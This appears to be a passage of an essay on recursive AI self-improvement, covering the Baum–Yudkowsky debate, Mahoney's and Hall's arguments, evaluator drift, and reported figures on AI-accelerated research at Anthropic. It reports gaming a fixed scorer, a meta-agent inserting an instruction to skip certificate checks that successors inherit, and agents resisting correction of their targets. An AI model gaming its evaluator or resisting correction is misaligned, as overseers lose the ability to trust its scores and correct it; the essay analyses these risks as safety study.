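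A fixed standard causes a different problem if it has a highest score. No version of the puzzle program can score higher than one that solves all 100 puzzles, so the program stops improving there. It could keep improving under a standard without a highest score, such as the length of the longest number that a version can factor in an hour.

### The auctioneer at the top

Eric Baum, the computer scientist who wrote *What Is Thought?* (2004), doubted that a fixed top level would hold a machine back. He suggested that the very top of an intelligent system may be, and perhaps has to be, a module that "actually knows very little". Yudkowsky quoted Baum's case in full on the SL4 mailing list in July 2006 and answered it.

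His example was the auctioneer in a Hayek system. Such a system, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, is an economy of small programs that bid for the right to act, and the auctioneer picks the highest bid. Suppose a customer pays 50 coins for each solved puzzle. A program that can finish simplified puzzles bids 40 coins, earns the 50 and gains 10. Its 40 coins go to the program that simplified the puzzle, which had paid 25 for its own turn and gains 15. If a program pays 25 but leaves the puzzle as hard as before, the next bid may be only 5, and the program will soon run out of money. The economy gets better at solving puzzles, although the auctioneer only compares bids and its code never changes.

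Baum thought the top level couldn't be very clever for the same reason that Hayek thought nobody could plan an economy. Even if the top could keep improving, he expected that leaving it alone and adding better levels below could produce an equally powerful intelligence. He suspected that evolution had done this. Bacteria already had a unit that picked the best alternative according to simple signals of pain and reward, and later evolution mostly improved the information that reached it.

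Yudkowsky replied that a simple process can contain a great deal of knowledge, as a huge table of answers does. He said Hayek's argument shows at most that the top level can't be as clever as the whole machine, unless it is the whole machine or the rest does no thinking. He added that one could equally blame the failure of planned economies on a top level that was too simple. But his main reply was that levels have little to do with recursive self-improvement, because "It's the agent's entire intelligence that may be turned to improving itself". He asked why this should become less interesting if the agent's top level is simple.

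Yudkowsky seems right about ability. The programs in Baum's economy could redesign one another, their programming language and the chips they run on while the auctioneer kept comparing bids. But the top level still affects what the machine becomes good at. A program that found a way to collect the 50 coins without solving the puzzle could outbid the programs that solve it, and the auctioneer would let it act.

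#### Weak and strong self-improvement

The exchange began with a distinction Yudkowsky had drawn in 2002. In weak self-improvement, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on content. His examples were evolution working on our ancestors' genes and human brains working on culture. In strong self-improvement, better content also makes the improver more intelligent.

Suppose the puzzle program's modifier needs ten days to find an improvement. If the modifier stays the same, ten improvements take 100 days. If each improvement also makes the modifier 20 per cent faster, ten take about 50 days. If this continued, the machine would find infinitely many improvements within 60 days, so they can't all be equally easy to find.

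Baum saw no real difference between the two kinds. Language let people pass on and improve methods of thought, and some of these, such as the axiomatic method, help people find further methods. Yudkowsky answered that culture only uses a brain it did not build. His principle was "The further down you reach, the more power." Advice to try to falsify your theories may help a person, he argued, but it does nothing for a rock it is carved on. He challenged Baum to speed up his neurons from 200 to 200 million cycles a second by thinking.

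Baum's examples show that the distinction is a matter of degree, because a process can improve some parts of its improver and not others. Yudkowsky's example shows that the degree matters, since no method of reasoning has made every later thought a million times faster. Neither point requires the standard to change. Yudkowsky was talking about changing the hardware, while Baum's fixed part, the auctioneer, is at the top level. A machine could therefore rebuild its chips without changing its auctioneer.

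Baum and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether finding intelligent programs is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the time growing explosively as the cases get larger. Baum thought that finding intelligent programs was NP-hard, and that this explains why progress needed so many brains. Yudkowsky replied that if it were, evolution could never have advanced step by step, because small improvements to NP-hard problems don't add up. This is too strong. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, but repeatedly uncrossing pairs of roads usually gets within about 5 per cent of the best route. NP-hardness may therefore limit only the last part of the improvement. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar, writing that a machine could make an enormous leap before it stopped improving.

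### Can a program test a cleverer one?

The customer in Baum's economy is an outside test. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked the same mailing list for a model of self-improvement without an outside test. He wanted a simulated world in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, because somebody else chooses their fitness function. He also ruled out simulations in which the agents receive information on how to improve. In a follow-up, he added that each parent must have "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He saw no reason to believe that people were close to building this with intelligent agents if nobody could build it with very simple ones.

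#### The argument from complexity

One of Mahoney's arguments was that no program can output a program of greater algorithmic complexity. The complexity K of a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If P outputs Q, then P is itself a description of Q, so

K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c,

where c is a small constant. This is correct, but complexity isn't ability. A million random digits are far more complex than a program that multiplies numbers, and they can't do anything. Conversely, a short program that tries every possible proof in order will eventually prove every theorem that has a proof. A successor can be much faster or more capable without being more complex.

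The limit also applies only to a program that receives no information from outside. Human brains can learn more than our genes contain because they take in information from the world. In the same message, Mahoney estimated that brains learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge, compared with only 10⁷ bits in our genes.

Even without new observations, more computation can make old ones more useful. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example of a single 1 hidden among n positions that otherwise contain 0. A learner that has looked at b positions has gained, on average,

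log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits.

With eight positions, it has gained 2 bits after four looks and all 3 after seven, although the data never changed. Similarly, a better successor may get more from evidence its parent already had, but no more than that evidence contains.

#### The argument from testing

Mahoney's other main argument was that an agent able to reliably test a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent. The natural reply, as it was to Wallace, is that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Mahoney considered this reply himself and listed tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark, such as factoring large numbers, proving theorems and winning at chess. An agent could, for instance, play chess against a slightly changed copy of itself, with the loser dying.

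He found several faults in this model. The copy might not accept the rules, and could kill its opponent after losing its queen. The agents might also solve chess, which would end the improvement. Factoring larger and larger numbers avoids that problem, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. We believe it only because many people have failed to find a fast method, so success shows that an agent is slightly better than those people.

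Comparing two systems doesn't require a proof that the problem is hard. If a child factors 300-digit numbers in the time its parent takes to factor 250-digit numbers, the child is better at factoring, and the parent can confirm this by multiplying the factors. Each step of self-improvement also requires only a slight advantage.

Mahoney's last worry was that changed copies would on average be worse than their parents, and that contests between them wouldn't detect intelligence well enough to compensate. How well contests do this depends on their length. Suppose that one change in 100 helps and the other 99 do harm, and that the better program wins 60 per cent of games. If a single game decides whether the parent or the copy survives, only about 1.5 per cent of the surviving copies will be better than their parents. If they play 101 games and the overall winner survives, about a third will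 be better, and with 1,001 games nearly all will be.

So the argument from testing fails for abilities that are easy to check. It is much stronger for general intelligence, because skill at factoring is weak evidence of other abilities. A parent with sole authority over its tests also has to decide which abilities matter, and it can't do that by multiplying factors to check an answer.

Later work has produced partial examples of recursive self-improvement. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* describes models that train on their own answers. They went far beyond what they first learned, progressing from adding 10-digit numbers to 100-digit numbers without apparent saturation. Mahoney would probably not accept this as an example, because people chose the task and raised its difficulty in controlled steps.

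Huang, Block and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a model can gain from its own outputs even though processing them adds no information, a mechanism they call sharpening. If a model gives the right answer in 10 per cent of its attempts but can recognise it, 32 independent attempts have about a 97 per cent chance of producing it at least once. A successor can then learn to give that answer immediately. If the right answer never appears in the attempts, the successor cannot learn it this way.

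### Hall's threshold of universality

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many AI researchers thought self-improvement always stops eventually, and called the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades, learning programs had become stuck at disappointingly low levels, and the usual examples were EURISKO and Lenat's earlier program AM. Hall agreed that those programs got stuck but asked whether every possible program would.

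Hall used "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. A mind that can build its equal isn't necessarily universal, since it may be unable to build anything better. Speed isn't enough either. Hall calculated that a human-level program running 1,000 times as fast as a person could take a college course in ten minutes, but there might still be ideas it could never learn.

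Hall considered three main arguments against universality. Animals learn, but a chimpanzee will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however much time it has. No AI program had shown such an ability either. Finally, a program that learns quickly must assume a lot about what it will find, and these assumptions restrict what it can learn.

On the other side, Hall pointed out that evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds. If all such searches stalled as AM did, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He found the example of the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die, but the community can try many different assumptions at once, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so he concluded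 that "The universality hypothesis is true."

That conclusion is too confident. Nobody has seen an upper bound on science, but one may still exist. Much of science's growth has also come from adding scientists. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Scientists also improve their theories with new evidence, not only by examining one another's work. Hall's example of a useful maverick, Alfred Wegener, proposed that continents drift, and geologists came to accept the idea in the 1960s largely because of new measurements of the sea floor.

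Hall expected a slow takeoff because machines would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before feedback could become unlimited. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, "not programmers". But programming was one of the first professions AI changed. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026.

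*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a newer threshold based on how well a model understands itself. Current models can't reliably predict the benefits of changes to their own structure, so the changes they make are shallow. The paper's claim that self-improvement "consistently saturates" fits much of the evidence, but the models that learned to add 100-digit numbers are an exception, at least on one narrow task.

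### Feedback from outside the loop

A different explanation is that improvement stops when a machine has no information that could show it to be wrong. Zenil and colleagues begin with a model that trains its successor to imitate it. If Q is the distribution of the model's outputs and R is the successor's distribution, the successor's average error in predicting them is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q, which training can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, which is no improvement.

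In practice the copy will be worse, because a limited sample misses rare outputs. In a simple model, each generation copies the output frequencies in N samples from the previous one. If diversity is the chance that two random outputs differ, it is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N in each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the diversity remains after 100 generations.

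Outside information can prevent this even if its share keeps falling. Suppose a fixed outside source supplies 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on. The original error shrinks to 1/2 of its size after one update, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three, and it approaches zero. But if the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

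Outside information needn't come from people. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof however confident its author is. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish autonomy from isolation, since a machine could work without human help and still run experiments that prove it wrong.

Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round restored progress, which suggests that a little outside information can help a lot. But nobody has established how much outside information longer or more ambitious processes need.

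The difficult case for Zenil and colleagues is a machine whose evaluator must improve too. Winning at chess is a fixed goal, but an intelligence explosion would need progress in fields where nobody knows in advance what to measure. As the machine controls more of the evaluation, fewer checks prevent it from counting agreement with itself as success. Under this argument, any particular evaluator can change, as long as evidence from the world can still override the one in use.

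A system called A-Evolve-Training did this on a small scale. According to Chen and colleagues, it spent several weeks improving the training of a language model with no person involved. It detected that its own development score was reaching record highs while results on an external measure weren't improving, and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. The system corrected its evaluator only because it had an external score that it couldn't rewrite. Its final result was 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry.

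### What the AI companies' figures show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says it hasn't reached this point, but reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. This figure is self-reported, and more code isn't the same as more research. METR (2026) calculated in July that such an increase would still more than double a researcher's output, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. In one of its models, the standard Cobb–Douglas formula from economics, output would be about √8, or 2.8, times as high if researchers had previously spent half their time coding.

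Anthropic's other well-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning it does most of the work while a person supervises. Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, explains how the company measured this. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 activities, another investigated how each was done, and a third rated Claude's part on a six-level scale. The share that Claude led rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), no activity was fully autonomous. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) adds that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time.

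All of these figures are self-reported. The 26 per cent figure is also weak because Claude rated Claude's work, so the evaluator shares its mistakes with the system it judges. If newer versions are more inclined to give themselves credit, the index will rise even if there is no change in who does the research.

#### METR's investigation

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

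According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it called this uncertain. It found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure is self-reported too, and hard to compare with a 1.9-fold increase in the speed of progress. Either the estimates are too high or much of the extra work adds little to the models' abilities. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

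Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster and increase the risks.

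Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when progress is, or is likely to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its investigation, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

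#### How strong is the feedback?

Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement helps research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this balance for a whole research organisation, including its people. The outcome depends on how much each gain in ability raises research productivity, how quickly further gains become harder, and how long a gain takes to reach the researchers.

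The puzzle program's modifier illustrates the balance. The first improvement takes ten days, and each one makes the modifier 20 per cent faster.

| Each improvement is harder than the last by | Time for ten improvements | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 days | They come faster and faster |
| 10% | 70 days | They come faster, but the pace rises more slowly |
| 20% | 100 days | The pace stays the same |
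| 30% | 147 days | They come more and more slowly |

Delay also limits how often a system can improve itself. If each new version needs 30 days of training before it can help, the system can't complete more than one round every 30 days, however clever the modifier becomes.

In a 2008 essay summarised in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that such a process, applied to itself, should either flatline or take off. Progress at a human pace would require the gains to match the growing difficulty almost exactly, as in the third row of the table. METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress looks like neither extreme, but it doesn't refute him, because people still do an important part of the work. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, the evidence that would help most here.

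Economists can't yet settle the question either. Chen and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's study of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One of its models implies that research labour can replace computing power, so software could speed up its own development. The other model implies that extra labour is of little use without extra computing power, and vice versa.

#### Who chooses the research

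According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Anthropic says that AI systems now carry out much of the work, but that deciding which problems matter remains a bottleneck. OpenAI claims to be making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Both companies are reporting on their own work.

Carrying out the work doesn't guarantee good research either. In Chen and colleagues' ResearchArena test, coding agents carried out every stage of research projects and wrote papers about them. Automated reviewers that saw only the papers scored the best agent's about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the underlying work, and checks by people, showed that these scores were too high.

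Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research into two tasks. The first is judging a proposed project, and researchers can test how well a model does this. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic when judging 1,099 proposals that human reviewers had already rated. The second task is deciding which questions deserve attention, including when to abandon one that still scores well. This is much harder to test because any test depends on a prior assumption about what is worth pursuing. People who set research priorities therefore do part of what a top level does.

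### Three claims about improvement

The claim that a fixed top level limits self-improvement can mean that improvement stops, that it continues towards a fixed target, or that the target can't improve. Each meaning has different consequences for alignment (whether the machine does what people want).

#### Improvement stops

None of the arguments so far shows that a fixed top level makes improvement stop early. If improvement does stop, the level at which it stops matters most for safety. People could probably still check and correct a machine that stopped at their own level, but they might not be able to if it stopped after the enormous leap that Yudkowsky described. Any faults the machine has when it stops improving will remain until someone outside removes them.

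#### Improvement continues towards a fixed target

This is closest to Baum's view and to current practice. METR's estimate also concerns this kind of improvement, since it tracks benchmark scores, which can't show whether anyone's goals got better.

The main danger is that an error in the target becomes more harmful as the machine improves. Suppose the puzzle program's scorer accepts one in a million wrong answers by mistake. A version that makes 100 random guesses has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such an answer, but a version that makes ten million will almost certainly find one, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

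Errors outside the target can become locked in too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Hyperagents some tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which no independent authority has confirmed. The meta-agent added an instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further evolution on clean ones. Presumably the instruction persisted because it didn't lower the program's score on the clean tasks.

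People can still correct a target that the machine itself cannot change. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents that analyse their own mistakes and train improved models automatically, while release to customers depends on fixed external tests. The company can change those tests if they reward the wrong thing. This protection works only if someone notices the problem and the machine doesn't resist the correction. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would resist it. Chen and colleagues warn that a system can be honest and well tested and still pursue a question that is no longer worth answering, which its own scores would not reveal.

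#### The target itself improves

A machine that could improve its own target might correct its designers' mistakes, but its scores alone can't show that it has done so. Pu and colleagues point out that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect only a change in what it measures. Suppose the puzzle program replaces version B, which solves 70 puzzles, with version C, which attempts 95 and solves 50. If it also starts counting attempts, its score rises from 70 to 95. One can divide this gain of 25 into two parts:

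95 − 70 = (50 − 70) + (95 − 50) = −20 + 45.

The new version lowered the score by 20, and the new standard raised it by 45. To calculate this, someone must keep the old standard and apply it to the new version. This comparison shows how much the standard has changed, but not whether the change was a mistake.

Sometimes we can find out whether a new way of judging results is better than the old one. Medical researchers adopted blind trials, in which patients don't know which treatment they received, because earlier methods had led them to approve treatments that didn't work. They could judge both methods by whether patients recovered. But blind trials were a better way of measuring recovery, so the target stayed the same. A-Evolve-Training's correction of its development score also improved the measurement while keeping the same target.

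If a machine starts to value something new, there may be no such shared measure. People would then have to decide whether they approve of the new target, and a persuasive machine could influence their decision. Gradual drift, like that of the three puzzle scorers, would make the decision harder, so people would need to keep a copy of the original target and be able to restore it.
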